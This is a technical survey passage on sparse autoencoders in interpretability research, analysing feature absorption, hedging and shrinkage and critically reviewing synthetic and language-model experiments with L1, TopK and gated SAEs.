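Even with a suitable threshold, Theorem 3.8 shows only that an encoder can produce the absorbing pattern, not that training favours it. Tang and colleagues also list two of the framework's assumptions as limitations: features occur independently, and inputs rarely contain more than one. Parents and children always occur together, which conflicts with both assumptions. The theorem avoids this conflict by representing a parent only as a set of sub-concepts, but this leaves no separate parent direction for a child latent to absorb.

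The loss comparison therefore explains absorption better than the idea that training gets stuck in a poor local optimum. If getting stuck were the main cause, better optimization should reduce absorption. But if the objective itself favours absorption, better optimization could produce more of it, and avoiding it would require a different objective.

### When the parent latent replaces its children

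"Absorption" can also refer to the reverse event, in which a parent latent fires and the child latents stay silent. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold a sparsity penalty must reach for this to happen.

Their model is a family of child features that share a parent direction u. Child i has the direction u + αr_i, where the directions r_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to u and to each other. The number α sets how much each child differs from the parent. When k children are active, the activation is

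ku + α(r_1 + … + r_k).

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of coding this activation. Child coding uses one latent for each active child, so it makes no error and costs λk. Parent coding uses a single latent along u, with a value of k. It loses everything specific to the children, which adds α²k to the loss, but pays only λ for sparsity. Parent coding is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, or

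λ ≥ λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

For α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children, 0.375 with three and 0.3125 with five, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. If apple, banana and pear are all active and λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with child coding and 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 with parent coding, so the parent latent replaces the child latents. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with child coding and 1.05 with parent coding, so the child latents remain in use. With one active child, parent coding never has the lower loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

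This threshold does not predict when a "starts with S" latent will skip the word "short", because child coding is already complete absorption in the sense of Chanin and colleagues. Each child latent adds the parent direction along with its own, and no parent latent fires. A faithful code would use one latent for u and one for each active r_i, with a loss of λ(k + 1). This is always λ more than the loss of child coding, so the faithful code never has the lowest loss for any positive λ.

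| | Child latent absorbs the parent | Parent latent replaces the children |
|---|---|---|
| Silent latents | Parent | Children |
| Information missing from the reconstruction | None | What distinguishes the children |
| Sparsity pressure needed under L0 | Any | λ above α²k/(k − 1) |
| Active children needed | One | At least two |

Zhang and colleagues recognise that their threshold does not cover the effect Chanin and colleagues measured. They attribute that effect to the dynamics of L1 training, but the two-feature comparison shows that an L0 penalty also favours it.

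The theorem also compares only two pure codes. Zhang and colleagues show that mixed codes, which combine a parent latent with latents for some of the r_i, never beat both pure codes at once. But other codes can. With two active children and α² = 0.25, activating one child's latent at 1.8 leaves a squared error of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the parent latent. Once λ exceeds 0.45, that child latent alone therefore gives a lower loss than either the parent latent or both child latents. A latent for that particular pair of children would do better still, because it would leave no error, but a large family would need many such latents.

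Zhang and colleagues first checked the threshold on 30 combinations of family size and α². For each, they drew 20,000 synthetic activations in which every child was active with probability 0.3, and found the penalty at which parent coding gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. This penalty differed from the prediction by at most 5.3%. The result is weak evidence for the theory because no SAE was involved. The check evaluates the same two loss formulas on each input, so it mainly tests whether the threshold can be predicted accurately from the most common number of active children instead of the whole distribution.

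A stricter test used trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch from child coding to parent coding came within one unit of the predicted latent budget. The prediction failed for all four combinations with families of 16 children. The dictionaries in those four contained both parent latents and latents for individual children's differences, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mixed strategies. Their theoretical comparison doesn't predict this outcome, because a mixed code never has the lowest objective value of the three. TopK also has no λ, so even the 12 successes support the threshold only by analogy. The same paper applies the theory to word families in a language model, where the true features are unknown.

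### Absorption as a mismatch between sets

Both comparisons assume that features have directions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines absorption without directions, treating a concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. A child concept is a subset of its parent. Absorption occurs when the parent's latent fails to fire on a part of the child set with positive probability.

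This definition is easy to apply to labelled data, but it can't separate absorption from vanishing because it counts every miss, whether or not another latent takes over. Their experiments suggest the distinction matters. Across 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate for first letters correlated at 0.95 with the misses that another latent covered, but only at 0.15 with all misses.

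Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the Gemma results that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, rather than a child absorbing its parent. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the latent closest to "starts with S" responded roughly to an S near the start of a token, and it missed 682 tokens that begin with S. A latent for the fragment "st" covered 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. In 99.99% of cases, as in this one, neither the absorbing latent's set of tokens nor the parent latent's contained the other, and about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not begin with the relevant letter.

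The sparsity argument is compatible with this, since features that merely occur together also create some pressure to merge. But the strict two-feature model describes these cases poorly, because it assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. The mechanism in TopK SAEs also differs from the one in the ReLU example. On the tokens that the parent latent missed, its pre-activation was usually positive, but it was not among the k largest, so TopK set it to zero. In the ReLU example, the encoder subtracts the child direction, which brings the pre-activation itself to zero.

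Relaxing the sparsity constraint reduced absorption, as expected. As L0 increased, the probability that the parent latent fired along with the child latent rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At the highest L0, however, the latents had become polysemantic.

### Efficient code or error

Because "short" always starts with S, activating both the "short" latent and the "starts with S" latent encodes the first letter twice. Absorption can therefore be seen as an efficient code rather than an error. On this view, the "starts with S" latent correctly detects words that start with S, except "short", and its label is wrong. This is compatible with the set-based account, which describes absorption as a mismatch between a latent's label and the inputs it covers.

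Whether absorption makes a code more efficient depends on how we measure the code's length. In information theory, reporting an event that is certain takes no bits. Once we know that the "short" latent is active, an active "starts with S" latent adds no information, so an ideal code could include it without getting longer. L0 and L1 still increase because they sum over latents regardless of which ones imply others. The absorbing code is shorter by those measures, but it isn't necessarily less redundant.

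Whether absorption is an error also depends on what the SAE is for. The absorbing code compresses activations as accurately as the faithful one and with fewer latents, but it can mislead as a description of the network. If the network stores u and v separately and uses u to spell "short", a faithful description should show the parent feature as active on that word. The absorbing SAE instead includes the parent feature's direction in another latent, and how much of it is included can change with λ, k and the number of latents, none of which are properties of the network.

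The parent feature's strength can still be recovered if we know u. On "short", the child latent has a value of 1.41 and its decoder direction has an inner product of 0.71 with u, so it contributes 1 along u. Summing these contributions over all active latents gives the parent's full strength in this example. But anyone who already knows u can measure the parent feature directly from the activation and does not need the SAE to find it.

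## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Feature overlap, the sparsity penalty and absorption all lower latent activations, but under different conditions. On synthetic data, a researcher can identify the cause by activating features alone or in chosen combinations. The table also includes hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent.

| Cause | Latent when its feature is alone | Latent when other features are present | Decoder directions |
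|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Accurate | Too low if the overlaps are negative | Correct |
| L1 penalty | Too low, by an amount that grows with λ | Too low | Correct in simple cases |
| Absorption | Accurate | Zero or too low, but only when the child is present | The child latent's direction contains the parent's |
| Hedging | Slightly too low | Too high when a positively correlated feature is present | The latent's own direction contains the correlated feature |

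Most of the experiments below compare directions, not activations, so they can reveal absorption and hedging but not shrinkage.

### Purity at different sparsity levels

Cui and colleagues tested their theory on 200 features in 20 dimensions. They trained a small ReLU network, like the one in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, to learn the feature directions, then trained an SAE with 200 latents on the resulting activations. They varied the sparsity S from 0 to 1 and drew each present feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1.

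To measure latent purity, the researchers encoded each sample's features one at a time, with all the others set to zero. For each latent, they summed the activations each feature produced across samples and counted the features whose total exceeded a threshold, so a pure latent has a count of one. The average count fell clearly as sparsity S rose, which they take as confirmation that SAEs recover features fully only under extreme sparsity.

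This measure cannot detect shrinkage from overlap, because that shrinkage never affects a feature that occurs alone. The trend is also hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, under which the best weights are W_p^T at every S. An SAE with those weights responds to a lone feature in the same way at every S, so its purity would change only if W_p did.

W_p may well have changed. If the researchers retrained the first network for each S, it probably dropped features at low S, as Elhage and colleagues' network did. An SAE cannot recover a dropped feature because the activation contains no information about it.

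The measure also depends on S, because it adds up activations over samples and a feature is present in fewer samples when S is high. If a latent responds to the wrong feature at 30% of that feature's strength, the total of these responses over 1,000 samples averages 75 at S = 0.5 but only 1.5 at S = 0.99. With a threshold of 2, the unwanted response counts at S = 0.5 but not at S = 0.99, although the weights are the same. Cui and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. As noted earlier, 200 directions in 20 dimensions also break the theory's condition on overlaps.

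In the same experiment, reweighted SAEs had a lower recovery loss than ordinary SAEs at low S, and a similar reconstruction loss. The difference in recovery loss was larger when the researchers counted only the features present in each input. This is the most direct evidence for reweighting, because the recovery loss compares the strengths of latents and features. However, the paper's formula compares latent 1 with feature 1, latent 2 with feature 2 and so on, but trained latents come out in arbitrary order. Unless the researchers matched latents to features first, the loss mostly reflects how large the latents are rather than whether they are right.

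### Absorption in small toy models

"A is for Absorption", the paper that introduced the term, also tested absorption on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so overlap between features can't affect the result. The parent feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%, all at strength 1. The SAE had four latents and a very small L1 penalty.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) did, without changing how often the child occurred. The parent latent still activated at 0.99 when the parent occurred alone, but it dropped to zero when the child was also present. The child latent rose to 1.42, close to the √2 that the two-feature calculation predicts. The two independent features were unaffected. Since only the co-occurrence had changed, it must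 have caused the absorption.

Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the child at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.20 when the parent's strength was 1, 0.10 when it was 0.9, and zero when it was 0.75. These values fit the earlier expression a − δb with δ = 0.8. The child latent supplies 0.8 of the parent direction, and the parent latent supplies the rest. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of parents are weaker than 0.8, so the SAE absorbs almost as much as it can without making reconstruction errors. The fit isn't perfect, because δ = 0.8 predicts a child latent of 1.28 and the actual value was 1.37.

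In another variant, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent.

| λ | Parent alone | Both present | Child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Parent latent 1.00 | Parent latent 0.61, child latent 1.07 | Child latent 0.93 |
| 0.02 | Parent latent 0.98 | Parent latent 0, child latent 1.40 | Child latent 0.70 |

The activations match those of a child latent whose decoder direction tilts towards the parent, by about 21 degrees in the first row and 45 degrees in the second. The earlier formula for the best tilt correctly predicts that the tilt grows with λ, but it gives only 3 and 11 degrees, possibly because the training code scales the two parts of the loss differently. The parent latent's small drop to 0.98 when it is alone is the shrinkage we would expect from the penalty itself.

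Tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption, as the two-feature argument implies for a ReLU. It also removed absorption with ten features in nine dimensions, where the overlaps had a magnitude of about 0.1 and an SAE with separate weights still absorbed the parent feature. The tied SAE found all ten directions but no longer reconstructed its input perfectly, because its encoder had to use the same directions as its decoder and so could not cancel the interference between features.

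### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

Tied weights don't prevent hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. If a feature without its own latent is correlated with one that has a latent, the SAE can lower its average reconstruction error by hedging, which means mixing some of the first feature into the second feature's latent.

Their smallest example is an SAE with one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. Suppose that the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The decoder can't tell whether feature 2 is present too, so the squared error is lowest if it always adds the average amount. The decoder's offset supplies the average for inputs without feature 1. The latent therefore has to supply the difference,

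P(feature 2 when feature 1 is present) − P(feature 2 when feature 1 is absent).

This calculation predicts the direction of hedging in all four of the cases that the researchers trained.

| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Predicted share of feature 2 | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | No feature 2 |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | About +¼ |
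| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive at λ = 0.001, none at λ = 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

In the independent case, the offset pointed along feature 2 with a length of 0.2, also as expected.

A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so this extra penalty doesn't arise. When the correlation is negative, mixing in feature 2 makes the latent fire less, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. In both correlated cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the true features.

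Chanin and colleagues also computed the loss of a tied SAE with a single latent. Without the penalty, the best direction follows from a short calculation. If p₁ is the probability that the parent occurs alone and p₂ the probability that it occurs with the child, the latent should tilt from the parent towards the child by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2p₂/p₁.

For the hierarchy in the table, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.05, so the tilt θ is 13 degrees and the child's share is 0.24 of the parent's. The tilt lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent's activation is then 0.97 when the parent is alone and 1.20 when the child is also present. If the two occur together three times as often as the parent alone, the tilt is 40 degrees. In the researchers' loss curves, a penalty of λ = 0.1 did not noticeably move the minimum.

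On inputs that contain the child, hedging therefore makes the parent latent too strong, while absorption makes it too weak. Hedging gets worse as an SAE becomes narrower, and absorption gets worse as it becomes wider. Using a narrower SAE to avoid absorption may therefore increase hedging. Hedging is also a concern for nested SAEs, because their inner levels are narrow.

### Looking for hedging in language models

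A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, and nearly every feature is correlated with others. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect hedging to be normal in practice. To test this, they added 64 latents to SAEs already trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then trained the enlarged SAEs for another 250 million tokens. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents represent, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers measured how much of the change in the old directions lay along the new latents, and subtracted the amount that lay along 64 random directions. For comparison, they trained a copy of each original SAE on the same tokens without adding latents.

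On Gemma, this measure was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs became wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. BatchTopK SAEs scored higher than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages some positive hedging.

For example, one added latent fired on references to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the added latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other resources. The old latent looks like a parent that had contained part of its child.

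The measure probably overstates hedging because its baseline is random directions. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any changes to the old ones will tend to lie along the directions of greatest variation even without hedging. The measure may also fall with width partly because it averages over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE with 128 latents 50% larger, but the widest SAE only 0.1% larger.

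### A benchmark with 1,000 features

Tang and colleagues designed the Linear Representation Bench to satisfy the assumptions of their theory. Their earlier results for BatchTopK and feature anchoring, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, come from this benchmark. Each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, so an input contains ten features on average. When a feature is present, its strength is a minimum value plus a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution. The feature directions start random, and an optimizer reduces their positive overlaps until none exceeds a chosen limit, normally 0.1.

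JumpReLU recovered no features, like ReLU. The average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.98 for TopK but only 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU. Even if all 16,000 latents had random directions, the closest one would have a similarity of about 0.15. The ReLU encoder had therefore learned very little about the true directions. (The benchmark scores encoder directions. A good encoder may point away from its feature to avoid interference, so the decoders may have done better.)

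TopK's recovery stayed between 84% and 85% as the limit on overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.5. This isn't good evidence that overlap is harmless. Random directions in 768 dimensions rarely overlap by more than about 0.18, so limits of 0.2 and 0.5 allow nearly the same arrangements.

Adding features lowered the average similarity for ReLU SAEs from 0.36 with 800 features to 0.18 with 1,400, which is close to the level of random directions.

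Feature anchoring, which ties some latents to known directions, helped most for JumpReLU in an easier setting, where inputs had five features on average. There, it raised recovery of the unanchored features from 11.8% to 74.8%. With ten features, recovery was zero with or without anchoring.

### Too many or too few active latents

The benchmark also found that setting k too high in a TopK SAE can reduce feature recovery. With ten features present on average, recovery was 100% at k = 32, 93.9% at k = 64 and 86.7% at k = 128. When k exceeds the number of features present, latents can fire for absent features if this reduces the remaining reconstruction error.

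The same effect may explain why TopK recovered features better when more of them occurred together. Theory predicts the opposite, and JumpReLU's results matched that prediction.

| Average number of features present | TopK recovery | JumpReLU recovery | ReLU average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.2% | 11.8% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 84.9% | 0% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.19 |

These settings must be probabilities that a feature is present, although Tang and colleagues describe them as probabilities that it is absent, because the results labelled 0.01 are identical to the main results for S = 0.99. The paper's discussion treats the last row as the sparsest case and therefore describes the trend in reverse.

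TopK's recovery of 84.9% with ten features suggests that k was about 128 or more in this comparison, which is far too high for five or ten features but about right for 100. Another possible explanation is that common features are easier to learn because they appear in more training samples. Varying k and the number of features together could separate the two explanations.

Too small a k causes hedging even in an SAE with enough latents. Suppose two perpendicular features each occur independently on 20% of inputs, and the SAE has two latents but k = 1. When both features are present, only one latent can fire, and it reconstructs more of the activation if it tilts towards the other feature. Feature 1 occurs alone on 16% of inputs and with feature 2 on 4%, so by the formula for tan 2θ, the best tilt for its latent is 13 degrees, the same as in the hierarchy above. With k = 2, the SAE can reconstruct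 every input with the true directions, so tilting no longer helps.

In this example, the sparser SAE has the less pure latents. Researchers often prefer the sparser of two SAEs with similar reconstruction error because they expect its latents to be purer.

### Training runs that recover almost nothing

The toy models above have only a few features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested a much more crowded case. The experiment follows a protocol from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda, which set out to map when SAEs recover features and when they merge them.

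The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature is normally present on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, so an input contains about eight features. The features form 128 pairs, and γ sets the share of pairs that are parent and child. In those pairs, the child occurs only with its parent and is present on one input in 1,024. The SAEs use a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with half the squared error as the reconstruction term. Each training run made 200,000 updates, each on all 262,144 training samples.

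Full recovery means that each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a similarity of at least 0.95. A merge is a latent that is very close to a combination of two features but not close to either one alone.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 for each of ten settings, and found no full recovery and no merges. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with less than 0.2% of the activation's squared length missing. But the typical feature's closest latent had a similarity to it of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Random latents would score about 0.34, so training moved the latents closer to the true features but did not make them match. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true features.

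The paper's conclusion that no latent is close to any true feature is slightly overstated. In 44 of the runs, at least one feature had a match. There were 215 matches in total, or 0.4% of the possible number.

Changing the penalty had a clear effect. With half of the pairs nested, an input contains about six features, and the SAEs with 256 latents gave these averages:

| λ | Median similarity | Features with similarity of at least 0.90 | Active latents |
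|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |

Nesting had much less effect. At λ = 0.01, the median similarity stayed near 0.58 until more than half of the pairs were nested, then fell to 0.47 when all of them were. Even then, no latent merged a parent with its child. The fall is hard to interpret because nesting a pair also makes the child 32 times rarer. Doubling the number of latents to 512 at λ = 0.001 raised the median similarity from 0.57 to 0.71 and the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. In five of those 20 runs, some features had two matching latents.

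Another 200,000 updates at the best penalty raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on random batches of 4,096 samples, as is usual in practice, reached 0.739 and was 64 times as fast. Plascencia used this faster method for 3,300 more runs, which covered all 165 settings of the protocol. Again there were no full recoveries and no merges, and the average share of matched features did not exceed 4.6% in any setting. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features.

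### Why the codes stay dense

Plascencia suggests several reasons for the result, including the number of features present, the plain L1 penalty, the one-step encoder and the strict definitions of success.

The strict similarity threshold explains few of the unmatched features. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 would still leave an average of at least 220 of the 256 features unmatched in each of the ten settings. The definition of a merge does matter, because it covers only mixtures of two features. A latent that mixes five does not count, so finding no merges doesn't mean that each latent represented a single feature.

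The number of features makes recovery difficult but possible in principle. With the constant of about 2 from the earlier compressed-sensing experiments, 64 dimensions are enough to recover up to nine features at once. About 72% of inputs have nine or fewer features when none of the pairs are nested. When all the pairs are nested, an input has only about four features, but the similarity was no better.

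An L1 penalty allows dense codes because a hundred small activations can add up to less than eight large ones. Plascencia did not test TopK, but results on the Linear Representation Bench support this explanation, since TopK recovered most features there and ReLU recovered none from the same data.

However, L1 alone can't explain codes this dense. For any dictionary, the best L1 code for an input needs no more active latents than there are dimensions (64 here). If it had more, their directions would be linearly dependent, and we could shift activation between them until one reached zero without increasing the loss. The trained SAEs averaged at least 75 active latents in all ten settings. Some of these activations may be tiny, because the count includes anything above 10⁻⁸, but the encoder clearly wasn't producing the best code for its own decoder.

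A rough calculation suggests that the one-step encoder also makes the true dictionary a poor choice. If no pairs are nested and an SAE uses the true directions, the earlier bound on encoder interference implies that each feature shifts the other latents by at least 0.11 of its strength on average. With eight features present, each active latent is off by about 0.44, and together these errors add about 0.8 to the loss.

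The dense code described earlier, with one latent for each coordinate and one for its negative, avoids this error entirely because it reconstructs every input exactly. Its activations add up to about 27, compared with 12 for the true features. At λ = 0.01, the largest penalty in the experiment, that difference of 15 adds only 0.15 to the loss, so the dense code still has a much lower total loss. The penalty would have to be about 0.05 before the true features became competitive, though the exact figure is uncertain because offsets in the encoder could remove some of the interference. Training with a larger penalty would take little compute and would test whether the dense codes persist.

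Shrinkage is an unlikely reason for the poor results at λ = 0.01, because this penalty would reduce a lone feature with a strength between 1 and 2 by only about 0.01. Plascencia notes that the fall in similarity is consistent with L1 shrinkage but does not claim to have shown the cause.

### What this means for predictions from the best solution

The absence of merges seems to contradict the two-feature theory, in which the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child together. Plascencia concludes that theories about the best solution need not describe what training produces, but adds that the experiment does not show that training missed the best solution. The two-feature result assumes the best possible code for each input, whereas an SAE computes its code in one step. If the rough calculation above is right, the best one-step SAE for these data is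 also dense, and training may have come close to it.

The theory was much more accurate in the four-feature toy model, where the absorbing latent's activation was within 1% of the predicted value. In that model, the SAE had a separate latent for the parent feature, which could stay inactive when the child feature was present. In the crowded setting, hardly any feature had its own latent, so few latents could show absorption.

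Researchers can count the active latents in an SAE trained on a language model, but they can't check how similar its latents are to the true features. Plascencia's SAEs had more active latents than dimensions, while the SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had far fewer. The GPT-2 code is therefore not dense in the same way, although a sparse code can still contain hedged or absorbed features.

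## Shrinkage and reconstruction error measured in trained models

Researchers use substitutes for the recovery loss to look for shrinkage in trained models. They measure the length of the reconstructions, refit the latents with the decoder held fixed, run the model on the reconstructions to see how much worse it predicts text, and score how easily people or other models can describe the latents. The first three methods can reveal shrinkage from an L1 penalty, but none of the four can reliably reveal shrinkage from overlap, which can be severe even when the reconstruction is perfect, as in the opposite-pair example.

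### The length of reconstructions

In early 2024, researchers trained six SAEs with an L1 penalty, one for each layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 2,048 latents to represent 512-dimensional activations. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations.

An imperfect reconstruction should be somewhat short even without a penalty. To estimate how much of the shortness the penalty caused, the researchers froze the encoder, dropped the penalty, and trained the decoder together with a scaling factor for each latent. Each token kept the same active latents. The length after this fine-tuning is a rough guide to how long an imperfect reconstruction should be, and any increase in length reflects shrinkage that the penalty had caused.

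| Layer | Active latents | Length before | Length after | Share of the shortfall removed | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 80% | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 56% | 12% |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 46% | 10% |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 12% |

By this estimate, the penalty caused roughly half to four fifths of the shortfall in the first five layers. In the last layer, the reconstruction's length suggests no shrinkage, yet fine-tuning reduced the squared error as much as in any other layer. A large constant part of the activation may have hidden the shrinkage there, or the fine-tuning may have helped mainly by rotating the decoder directions.

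On average, fine-tuning lowered the squared error by 8.8%. It also closed 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) between the original model and one running on the reconstructions. Training only the scaling factors achieved about two thirds of each improvement, while training the unchanged SAE for longer gave almost no improvement. When the researchers also trained the encoder, many more latents became active.

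The scaling factors can be used to test the one-feature formula, in which the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation. If the formula is right, weak latents should need larger factors than strong ones, and how often a latent fires should not matter. In layer 5, the factors fell with a latent's typical strength, as predicted (a correlation of −0.71 on a log scale), but they also rose with its frequency (0.79). The formula is therefore incomplete. It ignores overlaps between active latents, which may differ between common and rare latents, but the experiment did not measure these overlaps.

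Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias γ, which accounts for imperfect reconstructions being shorter. On a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as the penalty increased, but it stayed close to 1 for gated SAEs. The paper reports the same result for the larger Pythia-2.8B, although the layers in those plots (6, 13, 20 and 27) are the ones it used for Gemma-7B.

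Newer measurements show the same bias. Chaudhry and colleagues found that an L1 SAE on Pythia-70M lost up to about 25% of the activation's magnitude with around 22 active latents. They designed their adaptive elastic net to eliminate shrinkage, but with about 128 active latents, its reconstructions were 0.88 times as long as the activations. It explained 85% of the variance, so without shrinkage the ratio should have been about √0.85, or 0.92. The elastic net therefore still shrinks activations, as its penalty weights would suggest, whereas the TopK SAE's reconstructions in the same comparison were as long as expected.

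Their synthetic data also show that the ratio can be close to 1 when reconstruction is poor. When all the feature directions shared a large common component, a TopK SAE had a ratio of 0.996 but explained only 47% of the variance. The common component accounts for most of an activation's length, and an SAE can reproduce it without getting the individual features right.

### Shrinkage in crosscoders

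Shrinkage can lead to a false conclusion about which features a model has. A crosscoder is an SAE that compares two models, such as a language model before and after chat training. It computes one set of latents from both models' activations, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. If one vector has a length near zero, researchers conclude that the feature exists only in the other model.

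Suppose the penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder directions' lengths. By the one-feature calculation, this subtracts λ from the feature's contribution in each model separately. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 in the first model and 0.08 in the second is reconstructed at strengths 0.9 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the first model even though both models have it.

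Refitting the second model's decoder without the penalty would reveal the mistake, because the best length for the missing direction would then be above zero. A crosscoder that directly limits the number of active latents, as TopK does, avoids the subtraction.

### Refitting the latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* looks for shrinkage on each input by refitting the latents' values in an ordinary SAE while its decoder stays fixed. The encoder determines which latents are active, and an optimizer then adjusts only their values to minimize the squared error, keeping them nonnegative.

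For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, refitting raised the activations on average, as expected if the penalty had lowered them. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. Refitting noticeably improved the reconstruction and the model's predictions for both types of SAE. So TopK activations are also inaccurate, but they are not systematically too low for their decoder.

This is good evidence that TopK avoids shrinkage from a penalty, but it is weak evidence about overlap. Training on reconstruction error alone already removes most of the average bias that refitting could detect. Refitting also cannot activate a latent that the encoder left at zero. On the French comment in a program, an SAE with weights W_p^T has one active latent, at 0.8 instead of 1. Refitting leaves it at 0.8, the best value when the code latent must stay at zero.

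Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a stronger version that replaces the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds latents one at a time for each activation and adjusts their values as it goes. The gap between this algorithm and the SAE's encoder was smaller for gated SAEs than for L1 SAEs. Correcting the strengths of the L1 latents did not fully explain the difference, so the gated encoder must also be better at choosing which latents to activate.

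The experiment also compared decoders independently of their encoders. For codes with 10 active latents, a decoder from an SAE trained with about 100 active latents worked better than one from an SAE trained with 10. The best L1 decoder, from an SAE with about 99 active latents, was roughly as good as the best gated decoder, from an SAE with about 20. This agrees with earlier evidence that an L1 penalty worsens the decoder directions. The researchers caution that L1 SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which inflate these counts.

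### The effect on the model's predictions

Two SAEs with the same squared error can differ in how much they disrupt the model, because errors in some directions affect its later layers more than errors in others. Researchers therefore replace the activations with the reconstructions and measure the increase in cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict text.

Reconstruction error is often reported as "loss recovered", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for replacing the activation with zeros. Zeros are such a poor replacement that almost any SAE scores well. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a cross-entropy loss of 2.54 normally and 30.36 with zeros. An SAE with 98% loss recovered at that layer would still raise the cross-entropy by 0.56, to 3.10.

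*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss when inserted into GPT-4. But the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By this standard, even a very large SAE leaves out a good deal that the model uses.

TopK's advantage over earlier SAEs was larger on this measure than on squared error. Part of that advantage presumably comes from TopK's lack of shrinkage, since refitting the ReLU latents also improved predictions. But the measure cannot separate the causes, because missing features, poor directions and weak activations all raise the loss.

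### Interpretability scores

Interpretability scores are even less sensitive to shrinkage. If every activation of a latent were half as large, the latent would still fire on the same inputs, and the same description would still fit.

A blinded study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues fits this expectation. Raters scored 342 latents from gated and L1 SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as uninterpretable (0), possibly interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (the paper gives the confidence level as 90% in one place and 95% in another). Removing most of the penalty's shrinkage made little or no difference to whether people could interpret the latents.

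The only evidence for the reweighted SAE on trained models is scores like these. Cui and colleagues obtained the Pythia-160M gains mentioned earlier using TopK SAEs with k = 32 and 32 latents per activation dimension. The table gives the accuracy of predictions from the latents' descriptions and includes results for a smaller exponent α, which makes the weights differ less.

| | Ordinary SAE | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
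|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over 12 layers | 76.1% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Smallest gain | – | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Largest gain | – | +4.5 points | +6.9 points |

Setting α = 1 improved scores in every layer, which is unlikely to be chance if the layers are independent tests. But the results have no error bars, so a one-point gain in a single layer could be noise. The best α also varied by layer, and α = 0.5 scored higher than α = 1 in layers 9 and 10.

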